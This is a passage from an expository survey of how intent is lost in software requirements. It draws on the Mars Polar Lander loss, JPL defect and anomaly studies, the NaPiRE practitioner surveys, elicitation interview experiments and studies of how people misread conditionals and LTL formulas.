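NASA launched Mars Polar Lander on 3 January 1999 to study the climate near the planet's south pole. On 3 December the craft turned to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth as planned. It sent no data during the descent and nobody heard from it again, so the review board appointed by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had to work from documents, code and new tests. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software probably shut the engines down too early. The board had "little doubt" about this, but could not rule out other causes without data from the descent.

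The lander's three legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while it still hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so the software shut them down as soon as one leg signalled contact. But the unfolding could make a sensor send a brief false signal.

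The left column of the table paraphrases the system-level requirements that JPL reproduces, and the right column shows what became of each in the software requirements.

| System-level requirement | Software requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry to keep the processor's load constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
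| Do not use the readings until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | None |
| Test each sensor before use with two readings in a row, and ignore any that appears to have failed | On enabling touchdown detection, mark a sensor as bad if two readings in a row show touchdown |
| Treat two touchdown readings in a row from one sensor as a landing | Report a landing on two touchdown readings in a row from any good sensor |

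The altitude limit was meant to protect against false signals. By the time the lander had descended to 40 metres, the legs would have settled and the readings would be reliable. But the requirement gave the altitude without the reason for it, so a reader who didn't know about the false signals could easily take it for a minor detail. The engineers who derived the software requirements left this sentence out and kept everything else.

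A further software requirement preserved part of the idea. It let the program check the sensors before it had permission to report a landing, so the designers knew there would be a waiting period, but they had no requirement to discard sensor signals from that period. Their program kept a flag for each leg, which it set after two touchdown readings in a row and never cleared. At 40 metres it tested whether any sensor was showing contact at that moment. The legs had finished unfolding about 63 seconds earlier, so a sensor that had sent a false signal during unfolding no longer showed contact and passed as healthy. Because the flag was still set, the program would have stopped the engines as soon as it had permission to act. The lander would have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. For the next lander, engineers fixed the fault with one line of code that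 cleared the flag.

Whether this happened on Mars depends on how long the false signals lasted. The program read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and set the flag after two touchdown readings in a row, so a signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always set it, and one shorter than 10 never would. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The longest signals lasted 26.5 milliseconds in one test and 25 in the other, so either would have stopped the engines early.

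The software violated the system-level requirement because the flag carried information from above 40 metres. But it satisfied the literal wording of the software requirements, which did not specify when the two readings had to occur. Anyone who formalized those requirements would have had to specify the timing. Let r mean that a good sensor has just given two touchdown readings in a row. The flight software violates the formula G (shutdown → r), which requires current readings, but it would have satisfied a formula that also accepted earlier ones. Even the stricter formula would have exposed the flaw only if the verifier allowed for false signals, because the proof would have succeeded under the domain assumption that sensors signal contact only on the ground.

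The project's engineers had several chances to notice the problem. A test of the legs in June 1997 showed the false signals, but nobody recognized their importance. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the false signals. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' signals. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The programmers tested only the stated requirements, so their tests did not cover the missing sentence.

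After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior specialists to work out how Mars Polar Lander's coming landing might fail. Their list included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns. The flaw was found only later, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down anyway.

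Which of the five patterns of loss applies depends on the starting document. The software team was missing a requirement, but the system-level document contained it, so starting from that document, the loss looks like a translation error between two pieces of prose. The designers also relied on a false domain assumption about the sensors, which others on the project could have corrected. Leveson adds in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the published software requirements seem to avoid any mention of what the software should not do, and that industry standards often forbid such negative statements. The system-level document had two negative statements, one of which became the positive instruction to mark sensors as bad, while the other disappeared.

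### Four other spacecraft

Leveson compares the lander with four other losses from the same period and finds poor specification practices in all of them. Ariane 5, a European rocket, exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity always fitted into a 16-bit number. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, the number overflowed, and the main and backup computers both shut down as their designers had intended. A reviewer would have had trouble spotting that the assumption about velocity no longer held, because the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements.

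Operators lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months in 1998. Someone had modified a command procedure without knowing about a requirement, recorded only in an email, to switch an automatic function back on each time a particular gyroscope stopped.

Everyone agrees that ground software for Mars Climate Orbiter produced thruster data in English units where the navigators expected metric ones, but accounts of the cause differ. The official investigators seemed to blame programmers for not following the interface specification. A journalist reported that JPL had never specified the units. The developers said that the specification did require metric units, but that the conversion factor was buried in an equation from an earlier mission, and they lost it when they replaced the equation. The accident was either a coding error or a missing requirement, depending on which account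 is right.

Leveson writes that almost all software-related aerospace accidents have involved flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. Her own cases only partly support this. In one, an engineer entered a wrong constant into the software of a Titan rocket, which left a military satellite in a useless orbit. In another, Mars Climate Orbiter, the developers' account also describes a departure from the specification. She also found that investigators of several accidents implicated the software without examining why anyone had made the error. In such cases, an outsider can often see what the software did wrong, but not whether the mistake began with a stakeholder, an analyst or a programmer.

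### Errors found in testing Voyager and Galileo

To estimate how common each cause is, researchers need many errors classified in the same way. In an early study of this kind, published in 1993, Robyn Lutz of JPL examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of her paper under the same title, 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's, together 54% of the total, were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

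Lutz traced each program fault back to the human error behind it, and then to the flaw in the development process that had made that error more likely. If her method were applied to Mars Polar Lander, the fault would be the uncleared flag, the human error would be the designers' ignorance of the false signals, and the process flaw would be the failure to pass on the results of the leg test.

The faults alone might suggest that the programmers were to blame. In about half of the safety-related errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), a function was present but behaved incorrectly. Other faults were missing operations, such as a check that an input was reasonable, and wrong values in a condition or limit. Wrong values were especially dangerous, since 73% of them were safety-related.

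The main human error behind all these faults was a failure to recognize or understand a requirement. Faults in the interfaces between components, however, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team.

Some of the 209 safety-related errors involved recognizing requirements, and missing requirements were a process flaw that contributed to nearly half of those. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications contributed to safety-related functional faults more than twice as often as to other functional faults. Lutz recommended, among other things, writing formal specifications in addition to prose ones. Formal specifications should help most with imprecision, because nobody can formalize a missing requirement until somebody notices that it is missing.

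Lutz's most useful result is probably the comparison between safety-related errors, which tended to come from inadequate requirements, and other errors, which came more often from the design phase. If she was too ready to blame requirements, the bias should have affected both groups, so it would not easily explain the difference. The absolute share of errors from each source is a less reliable guide to software in general. Integration and system testing normally follow programmers' tests of their own modules, which should already have removed many simple coding mistakes, so requirements errors may have been more common among those that remained.

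Two smaller findings agree with Lutz's. NASA (2013) describes a process review that traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors. Outside spaceflight, Lauesen and Vinter studied 200 of the 800 defect reports available a few months after a product's release. About half involved requirements, and missing requirements were the most frequent cause. Lutz and Mikulski report Lauesen and Vinter's findings in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, a later study that took a different approach from Lutz's first.

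### Anomalies in testing and in flight

A decade after her first study, Lutz and her JPL colleague Inés Carmen Mikulski examined reports of anomalies instead of defects. An anomaly report records any behaviour that surprises a tester or operator, even if the software did what its requirements specify. Such reports are therefore unusually good evidence of the gap between a specification and what people expect of a system.

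The researchers analysed 326 reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, written up to December 2002, and 189 of the most critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. Each researcher classified every report separately, and they settled differences in discussion. They looked for "requirements discovery", in which an anomaly reveals a new requirement or a misunderstanding of an existing one. The table gives their counts for its four forms, with percentages of all reports in each group.

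| What the anomaly revealed, and the response | Rover tests (326 reports) | Critical, in flight (189 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete requirement; software changed | 35 (10.7%) | 11 (5.8%) |
| Unexpected interaction between requirements; procedure changed | 3 (0.9%) | 7 (3.7%) |
| Confusion about a requirement; documents changed | 5 (1.5%) | 3 (1.6%) |
| Confusion about a requirement; nothing changed | 22 (6.7%) | 4 (2.1%) |
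| All four | 65 (19.9%) | 25 (13.2%) |
| All other anomalies | 261 (80.1%) | 164 (86.8%) |

Most anomalies therefore fell outside the four categories, which seems to contradict Lutz's earlier finding. Much of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. Anomaly reports cover procedures, documents and ground software as well as spacecraft software. The "confusion" rows include only testers and operators who misunderstood software that was working correctly. If a programmer misread a clear requirement, the software was faulty, so the case would not belong in any of the four rows. In the 1993 study, such misreadings were among the main causes.

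The two columns are not directly comparable either, because one covers all the test reports from a single project and the other covers only the most critical reports from seven projects. A fairer comparison uses only the anomalies that led to a change in flight software. Missing or incomplete requirements account for 35 of the 160 such anomalies in testing (22%) and 11 of the 44 in flight (25%).

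Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examine the eleven in-flight cases more closely. To their surprise, the anomalies rarely showed that an old requirement was wrong. Seven led to new requirements for rare events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily prevented a spacecraft from determining its position. In the other four, software had to compensate for hardware problems. One spacecraft had a damaged solar panel that would not unfold properly, and another had sensors that gave inaccurate readings when close to an antenna.

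These cases do not all show the same kind of loss. The case of the sensors near the antenna involved a false domain assumption, that their readings would be accurate. The damaged panel created a need that did not exist when engineers wrote the requirements. Lutz and Mikulski find it hard to see how a better requirements process could have prevented the post-launch changes, though they recommend exploring more fault scenarios in advance. Eleven is therefore an upper limit on the number of these software changes that came from intent lost during development.

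Some of the confusions arose without any unusual event. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening or removing it, the opposite of what most readers would guess. A formal specification would not have prevented this. The formula G (deploy → F closed) states the required behaviour correctly, but an operator who knows only the ordinary meaning of "deploy" will still send the wrong command. Jackson's remedy, an explicit rule for what each formal term refers to, would help if the operator read it. The project changed nothing, but according to the report, the same misunderstanding could happen on future spacecraft.

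Similar confusions came up repeatedly. People mixed up relative and absolute times, mistook an unavailable component for one that was not responding, and misread counters that software resets at intervals. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but it carried them out when it restarted. Lutz and Mikulski count this as correct behaviour because the requirements called for it, though they call the tester's expectation reasonable. But if operators generally expect such commands to have no effect, the requirement itself may be wrong. Anyone who judges correctness by the written requirement will still classify such a case as confusion.

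### NASA's list of 55 incidents

A later, longer NASA record, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, examines 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. The rest include well-known cases such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients lethal doses. In 85% of the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. A simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped, but wrong output may look normal until it causes harm.

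NASA's teams judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents. Prokop attributes these to unanticipated situations and missing requirements. Only 16% were traditional programming errors, such as mistyped code or two processes interfering with each other, and none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system. The teams also judged 16% to be "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could reasonably have discovered in advance. The loss of Mars Polar Lander counts as missing code but not as an unknown-unknown, which fits the evidence that people on the project had already seen the false signals.

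The 40% should not be read as the share of accidents caused by missing requirements, because Prokop studied how software misbehaves and left why engineers had programmed it that way for later research. She also doubts that anyone could have written some of the missing requirements beforehand. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment had a software failure involving the international date line. Prokop asks whether the specification should have mentioned the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the fault. If the specification required navigation to work everywhere, it already covered the date line, and the failure came from missing code rather than a missing requirement.

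### Selection, hindsight and missing denominators

All these figures depend on which failures were recorded. Prokop's list contains the incidents for which NASA's teams could find credible documentation, and these are likely to be the more spectacular ones. Anomaly reports also cover ordinary surprises, but only those somebody noticed. Mars Polar Lander flew for eleven months without any sign of its flaw, because its legs did not unfold until the last minutes. A specification that is too weak does not appear in any of these records until the system does something the specification should have forbidden.

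Hindsight affects what investigators count as an omission. Once they know how a system failed, they can nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented it. A careful analyst might not have thought of that requirement beforehand, or might not have chosen it from the thousands of other possibilities. The specialists who reviewed the lander before its arrival thought of the right failure but dismissed it. Prokop tries to allow for this with a category of unknown-unknowns, but she calls the category highly subjective.

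The same accident can also be classified in different ways. Leveson treats Ariane 5 as a case of unsafe reuse in which the requirements left out the new trajectory. Prokop's table lists it as a programming error with no missing code, because the software converted a number without protecting against overflow. Both descriptions are accurate, but a researcher who asks what went wrong in the program will find more coding errors than one who asks why nobody anticipated the failure. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, which covers more than two dozen mishaps, acknowledges that it can be difficult to attribute an accident unequivocally to software.

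Finally, none of these studies counts the requirements that were correct. Suppose two projects each record 100 errors, 50 of which come from requirements. Both would report that requirements caused half of their errors. But if one project has 500 requirements and the other has 10,000, and each of those 50 errors involves a different requirement, the first project got 10% of its requirements wrong and the second got 0.5% wrong.

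The share of errors due to requirements can also change when the requirements do not. If a project had 50 requirements errors and 50 coding errors, halving the coding errors would raise that share from 50% to 67%. The same would happen if language models wrote more reliable code from specifications that were no better than before.

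## Surveys and interviews about how requirements go wrong

Accident reports and anomaly records start from something that went wrong in a finished or nearly finished system, possibly years after the conversations that shaped its requirements. Researchers have studied those conversations more directly by asking practitioners about their projects and by recording interviews between customers and analysts. This evidence comes from ordinary companies as well as space agencies and includes losses that never appeared in a defect record, but it is limited to what somebody noticed.

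### The NaPiRE surveys

NaPiRE, short for Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering, is a series of international surveys of practitioners that began in 2012. Wiesweg, Vogelsang and Mendez (2020), in *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering*, know of no larger dataset of its kind. The third round, in 2018, had 488 respondents. *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (2019) reports that they came from 42 countries and that changes to the questionnaire sometimes prevent direct comparison with earlier rounds. The second round, which ran in 2014 and 2015, provides a full ranking of problems. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analyses its results.

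The researchers invited one person from each company or, in large companies, one from each business unit. Of the 354 organisations that took part, 228 completed the questionnaire. They came from ten countries in Europe and the Americas, and 74 of them were Brazilian. Each respondent saw a list of 21 problems drawn from earlier research, chose the five most critical, and described their causes and effects in free text. Respondents also marked which of the five they considered a major cause of project failure.

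| Problem | Chose it (of 228) | Linked it to project failure | Share of those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 | 39% |
| Poor communication with the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 | 48% |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 | 51% |
| Underspecified requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 | 37% |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 | 33% |
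| Poor communication within the project team | 62 (27%) | 25 | 40% |
| Stakeholders who confuse requirements with known solutions | 56 (25%) | 10 | 18% |
| Insufficient support by the customer | 45 (20%) | 24 | 53% |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 15 | 34% |
| Weak access to customer needs or business information | 42 (18%) | 16 | 38% |

Incomplete or hidden requirements ranked first. The researchers also grouped the companies by size and way of working, either agile (in short cycles with frequent feedback) or plan-driven (in phases fixed in advance), and this problem was among the top three in all six groups. One group had only four companies, but the pattern suggests that neither way of working eliminates the problem.

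The order is different in the last column, where respondents linked moving targets and weak customer support to project failure about half the time, but confusion between requirements and solutions only 18% of the time. That figure may be low because a project can miss the stakeholder's intent and still be called a success, which makes project failure a poor measure of lost intent. For example, a team could deliver the password system that Easterbrook's building manager asked for on time and within budget, and everyone might call the project a success even if strangers still got in.

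Moving targets do not always involve lost intent either. Respondents gave 61 causes for them, of which about 15% were changing business needs and about 13% were customers who did not know what they wanted. An old requirement may have been right when the analyst wrote it, before the business changed. When a customer did not know what she wanted, the analyst may have recorded a wish she never really held.

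The ranking also differs between Brazil and the other nine countries surveyed. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports that 31 of the 74 Brazilian organisations (42%) chose incomplete or hidden requirements, and 31 chose underspecified requirements, described in the questionnaire as allowing for various interpretations. Subtracting the Brazilian answers from the survey totals leaves 51% for incomplete or hidden requirements and 29% for underspecified ones in the other countries. Ambiguity therefore looks as common as omission in Brazil, but much less common than omission elsewhere.

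Respondents most often blamed lack of time (42 organisations) and the inexperience (41) and weak qualifications (31) of the people handling requirements. They also criticized customers, with one writing, "Customer is busy and skips meetings." These answers reflect the respondents' own views of their projects, and they may have noticed a customer's absence more readily than their own team's poor questions. The answers also mix causes with problems. For example, 30 organisations named poor communication with the customer as a cause, although it was on the list of problems.

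Wiesweg and colleagues tested the named causes indirectly, by training Bayesian networks on the 2018 answers. Such a network calculates how probable some facts are, given others. One version followed the logic of the survey, in which causes lead to problems and problems lead to effects, and a simpler version dropped this chain. When predicting a project's problems, the version with the chain identified on average 31% of those the respondent had reported, and the simpler one identified 57%. The simpler version's predictions were also more often correct (82% against 71%). These results give no support for treating the answers as an accurate account of what causes what, though they do not prove respondents wrong, because a model can predict well from correlations alone. Some categories also overlapped. "Lack of project management" and "poor project management" counted as separate causes, and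 "difficulties in project management" as an effect.

### Perceived problems and recorded defects

Other surveys also find that practitioners worry about requirements. *Req-Space* (2026) cites a 2018 Project Management Institute survey in which respondents could name up to three primary causes of project failure, and 35% included inaccurate requirements gathering. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries. Asked for the most critical problem leading to failure, respondents most often named difficulty in understanding the problem the system was supposed to solve. Nearly 17% said that their projects did not document requirements at all.

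Defect records support the surveys on several points. Missing requirements were the most frequent cause in Lauesen and Vinter's defect reports, and Lutz found that they contributed to many safety-related errors in spacecraft software. *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (2024), an industrial case study that used interviews, reports that missing requirements are among the defects with the greatest impact. Poor communication also appears in both kinds of evidence, though Lutz traced interface faults mainly to communication between teams and seldom within a team.

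The survey figures are percentages of companies, so they can't be compared directly with percentages of defects. Almost half of the NaPiRE companies chose incomplete or hidden requirements as a problem, whereas Lutz and Mikulski attributed only about 11% of the anomalies in the Mars rover tests to missing or incomplete requirements. Both findings can be true. Suppose each of 100 projects has 50 defects, 5 of which come from missing requirements. Missing requirements then cause only 10% of the defects, but all 100 project leaders may name them among their worst problems, especially if those 5 defects were expensive to repair.

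The surveys also leave gaps that the records fill. None of the 21 problems on the NaPiRE list is a false belief about the world, like the one behind the Warsaw accident. "Weak knowledge of customer's application domain" comes closest, but it did not reach the top ten. The list has no entry for mistakes in translating prose into logic, so the ranking cannot show how common they are. Few respondents worked in the industries that produce most accident reports. When the researchers coded the companies' business areas, finance came up 26 times, aerospace 5 times, aviation 3 times and railways twice.

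### Misunderstandings during interviews

An observer can sometimes catch a misunderstanding as it happens, whereas surveys rely on people remembering it. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation interviews*, staged 34 interviews in which one of the researchers played the analyst. The customers were 11 experts in fields such as medicine, statistics and art history, and 7 software engineers. Each brought one or more ideas for a new system. From the analyst's notes and the recordings, the researchers extracted 232 passages that he had found ambiguous, in the broad sense that he could not make sense of them or understood them differently from the customer.

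A customer who wanted an automated baby swing explained that her daughter relaxed when she felt "the novelty in the movement". The analyst took this to mean that the swing should change its frequency, which seemed sensible, so he asked nothing further. Later, while they were discussing the controls, she mentioned choosing sequences with three movements in one direction and two in another, and he realized that she wanted the swing to change direction. If the interview had ended earlier, he might have written a clear but incorrect requirement, and even a perfect translation into logic would have preserved the mistake. An interviewer, whether a person or a language model, has little reason to question an interpretation that makes sense.

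Misreadings that the analyst did not suspect at the time made up 7% of the ambiguous passages in interviews with domain experts and 1% in interviews with software engineers. These figures include only misreadings discovered before the interview ended, so the true shares were probably higher. The difference between the groups is hard to interpret because the experts' interviews were longer on average. Most of them also took place after the researchers had drafted the first version of their categories, so the analyst may have become better at catching his own mistakes.

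The researchers were mainly interested in tacit knowledge, which they define as relevant knowledge that a customer has but does not pass on. For example, an art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. The analyst asked whether the archives kept their pictures as .jpg or .tiff files. The historian checked whether this mattered and replied that "a digital archive does not exist". In many of the cases that interested him, the pictures existed only on paper, which he had not thought worth mentioning. The analyst found this out only because he had wrongly assumed that the archives were digital and asked about their file format.

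Clearing up the ambiguity brought out unspoken knowledge about the domain in 61% of the ambiguous passages from domain experts, and unspoken requirements in 59% of those from software engineers. One expert's remark about recycling fines puzzled the analyst, who believed that incorrect recycling went unpunished. The customer's municipality did impose fines, so the analyst's assumption would have been false for this system, though it may have been true where he lived.

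An analyst cannot uncover something that neither they nor the customer knows by asking about the customer's puzzling remarks. In an interview about a smart lift, the customer and the analyst discussed many functions and safety features but not the system's certification, because neither was aware of the issue at the time. Somebody would have had to consult the regulations, or an expert who knew them, to discover it.

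Ferrari and colleagues say they did not intend the interviews as a rigorous empirical study. The same researchers conducted the interviews, devised the categories and classified the passages, and the analyst had specialized in detecting ambiguity. Their examples show that these kinds of misunderstanding occur, but the percentages may not apply to other analysts.

*Interview Review*, a later study by Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues (2017), used less experienced analysts. In it, 38 students formed 19 pairs of customer and analyst. The student analysts attended a two-hour lecture on interviewing and then conducted interviews of about 20 minutes. A researcher and a professional analyst independently reviewed recordings of ten of these interviews. Of the 82 ambiguities that anyone noticed, the students noticed 44, and only the reviewers noticed the other 38 (46%). The reviewers could pause the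 recording, but they still missed 23 ambiguities that had prompted a student to ask a question. Some of these omissions may not be mistakes, since a remark that puzzles one listener can be clear to another.

The raw counts are more informative than the Cohen's kappa of −0.54 that the study also reports between students and reviewers. The study presents this value, which is worse than chance, as disagreement, but the calculation leaves out all the remarks that neither side found ambiguous. Without those remarks, kappa cannot rise above zero, however similar the two sides are.

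RE Magazine's *What is the relevance of requirements engineering research to practitioners* notes that researchers still debate whether students are suitable subjects. In this study, the instructor did not grade the interviews, and many student analysts accepted what their customers said without much questioning. Some customers proposed products, such as multiplayer games, that were far too large for the time available. Professionals would probably ask more questions, but their customers would also have real organisations and histories, and so more to leave unsaid. A follow-up, *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018), again found that reviews revealed a considerable number of undetected ambiguities. The method takes time. In the 2017 study, the reviewers spent 5 and 8½ hours on 2 hours and 37 minutes of recordings.

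### From misunderstanding to failure

A misunderstanding has to pass through several stages before it harms anyone. In *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*, Walia and Carver (2009) drew on 149 papers from software engineering and psychology to classify the human errors behind faulty requirements. They distinguish three things that often go by the same name. The table applies their terms to the baby swing, supposing that nobody had corrected the analyst.

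| Term | Meaning | Baby swing |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A mistake in somebody's thinking, such as a misconception of what a customer needs | The analyst thinks "novelty" means a change of frequency |
| Fault | The trace that an error leaves in a document or program | A requirement to vary the frequency |
| Failure | A departure of the running system from what users expect | The swing never changes direction |

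Defect records start from failures and faults, so investigators have to reconstruct the errors behind them. In interview studies, researchers observe errors directly but seldom trace them into a finished product. The NaPiRE list combines several levels. Incomplete requirements are faults, weak knowledge of the customer's domain can lead to errors, and lack of time is a condition that makes errors more likely.

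The distinction is useful in practice because one error can cause several faults. The analyst's misreading of "novelty" could have caused faults in the requirements for the motor, the controls and the user manual. Correcting only one of these faults would leave the others in place. Walia and Carver build on an earlier technique in which reviewers group related faults, work out the error behind them and search for other faults it may have caused.

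Errors can also arise after elicitation, when one specialist passes a correct requirement to another. In a safety-critical project, safety specialists may have to explain a hazard to systems engineers, who then explain it to programmers. Experts associate more with a familiar word than outsiders do, so they can write a sentence that seems complete to them but leaves out what the reader needs. Mars Polar Lander's altitude limit, for example, was passed on without the reason for it. Each handover is in effect a new elicitation, but the recipient may have only a document and no chance to ask questions.

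Commercial companies have similar chains of intermediaries. A NaPiRE respondent described sales teams, account teams and product managers who "act as proxies for the end user". *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 papers and identified the transfer of knowledge between domain experts and software engineers as a key challenge. Nearly all of those papers propose a method, technique or tool, so the review is better evidence that researchers recognize the problem than of how often knowledge is lost.

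### When stakeholders disagree

Sometimes the customer does not yet have a definite intent for the analyst to grasp. In one of the interviews staged by Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, a physician wanted software that would help general practitioners identify skin diseases, so that they would send fewer patients to dermatologists unnecessarily. He then described doctors who prescribed antihistamines when they should have prescribed antibiotics. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician decided that helping doctors recognize potentially severe conditions mattered more than preventing unnecessary visits. This could increase referrals, which he had originally wanted to reduce.

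Disagreements between people are hard to resolve. In the survey by Kalinowski and colleagues, 39% of respondents named resolving conflicts among the most difficult tasks in defining requirements, and 67% named managing customers' expectations. In the NaPiRE survey, 19% of companies chose inconsistent requirements as a critical problem. One respondent complained that "Sales shouldn't give wishful promises", which suggests a conflict within the company. These answers show that conflicts are common, but they don't show whose wishes prevailed or whether everyone affected had a say.

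Two groups of stakeholders may have no acceptable behaviour in common. For example, visitors to a hospital may want an unused lift to wait at the entrance, while surgeons want it to wait at the operating theatre. An analyst might write G (noCalls → F atEntrance) for the visitors and G (noCalls → F atTheatre) for the surgeons. An automated consistency check would pass, because a lift that shuttles between the two floors all night satisfies both formulas, although neither group wanted that. If each formula instead required the lift to come to rest at that group's chosen floor, no controller could satisfy both once the calls stopped.

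The stricter formulas therefore expose the conflict, but the hospital still has to decide which group to prioritize. If it chooses the entrance, the surgeons will still have to wait, even with a valid proof that the lift meets its specification. A researcher later studying the project might classify the surgeons' complaint as an inconsistent requirement if they had raised it early, a moving target if they raised it during development, or a missing requirement if nobody had asked them.

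## Experiments on how people read and write requirements and logic

In these experiments, researchers give many people the same sentence or formula and compare their answers. This reveals misunderstandings that could go unnoticed in an interview and shows how many people make the same mistake. Researchers have studied three steps on the way to a formal specification this way: reading the prose, writing the formula, and judging whether a finished formula is right.

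### Reading "if" sentences

Many requirements have the form "if A happens, then B shall happen". Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, asked 104 practitioners about twelve such sentences, some of which used "when", "while" or "after" instead of "if". Nearly all the respondents worked in Germany and read English as a second language. Four sentences described an automatic car door, which the researchers assumed everyone would understand. Four came from aerospace documents, which few respondents would know well, and four repeated the car-door sentences with abstract names such as "event A". For each sentence, respondents chose what happens if the condition does not occur and, if it does occur, when the consequence follows.

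Respondents gave 1,248 answers to the first question. In 51% of them, they answered that the sentence does not define what happens, and in 46.9%, that the consequence does not occur. The first answer means reading the sentence as a one-way implication (→), and the second means reading it as an equivalence (↔). In the other 2.1%, they chose an option that the researchers had included to catch careless reading. These are percentages of answers, not of people, so the same person may have read one sentence as an implication and the next as an equivalence.

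Respondents also disagreed about timing. In 37.1% of answers the consequence came at some indefinite later point, in 29.8% at the same time as the condition, and in 20.1% immediately afterwards. In the remaining 13%, respondents considered timing irrelevant. Even for the sentence with the most agreement, only 56 of the 104 respondents gave the same pair of answers.

The researchers illustrate the effect of this choice with the sentence "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown." The table gives four formulas for this sentence and four behaviours. In each behaviour, the system detects an error only at step 2. "Yes" means the behaviour satisfies the formula.

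| Formula | Message at step 2 only | Message at steps 2 and 3 | Message at step 3 only | Message at step 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (error → message) | yes | yes | no | no |
| G (error ↔ message) | yes | no | no | no |
| G (error → X message) | no | yes | yes | no |
| G (error → F message) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first two formulas differ only when the message stays on the screen after the error has gone. If the customer wanted the message to disappear, the one-way formula is too weak, because a screen that always shows the message satisfies it. If the customer wanted the message to stay until somebody had read it, the equivalence is too strong.

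Knowing the domain changed people's answers but did not bring them into agreement. For the car door, 54.3% of answers favoured equivalence and 45% the one-way reading. The one-way reading was slightly ahead for the aerospace sentences (53.1%) and the abstract ones (55%). The effect on timing was larger. For the aerospace sentences, 46.2% of answers were "at some later point", whereas for the car door most people expected the consequence at once or immediately afterwards, perhaps because everyone knows how a car door should respond. Respondents largely agreed that "while" means at the same time, but they disagreed most about the timing of "if" and "when".

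The survey may overstate the disagreement that would reach a finished system. "Not defined in the statement" describes the sentence, while "does not occur" describes the system, so two respondents could choose differently and still expect the same error screen. But anyone who formalizes the sentence has to choose a formula, and a verifier will check the system against only that formula. Fischbach and colleagues recommend asking the requirement's author directly whether the negative case also holds.

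### Writing temporal logic

Even when the author's intended reading is known, a formula can fail to express it. To capture the view that a condition is necessary, Fischbach and colleagues add the formula G (¬error → ¬F message), which they paraphrase as saying that if the error does not occur, the message does not occur either, "not even eventually". But in LTL, ¬error refers to a single step, not the whole behaviour, so the formula is much too strong. If there is no error at the first step, it forbids the message forever, even after a later error. The respondents never saw the formulas, so this mistake does not affect the survey's counts.

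Two computer scientists attended a talk in which a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience seemed to notice. The incident prompted *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), the first detailed study of such mistakes, which set out to learn how common they are. First, 90 students on a university logic course wrote and answered questions for one another. The team then gave the questions that had exposed the most confusion to 57 students on the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud.

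In each task, participants decided whether a given behaviour satisfied a formula, described a formula in English, or wrote a formula for an English sentence. The researchers had little trouble with the first kind of task. The table shows the share of wrong answers in the other two.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
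| From English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common error in writing was to leave out "always". One sentence described a red light that, each time it is on, goes off at the following step and comes back on one step later. A correct formula is

G (red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)).

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step. If the light is off at that step, any later behavior satisfies the formula.

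Another sentence required the red light to be on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Seventeen people, including two formal-methods researchers, made the same mistake with "eventually". They wrote

F (red ∧ X G ¬red),

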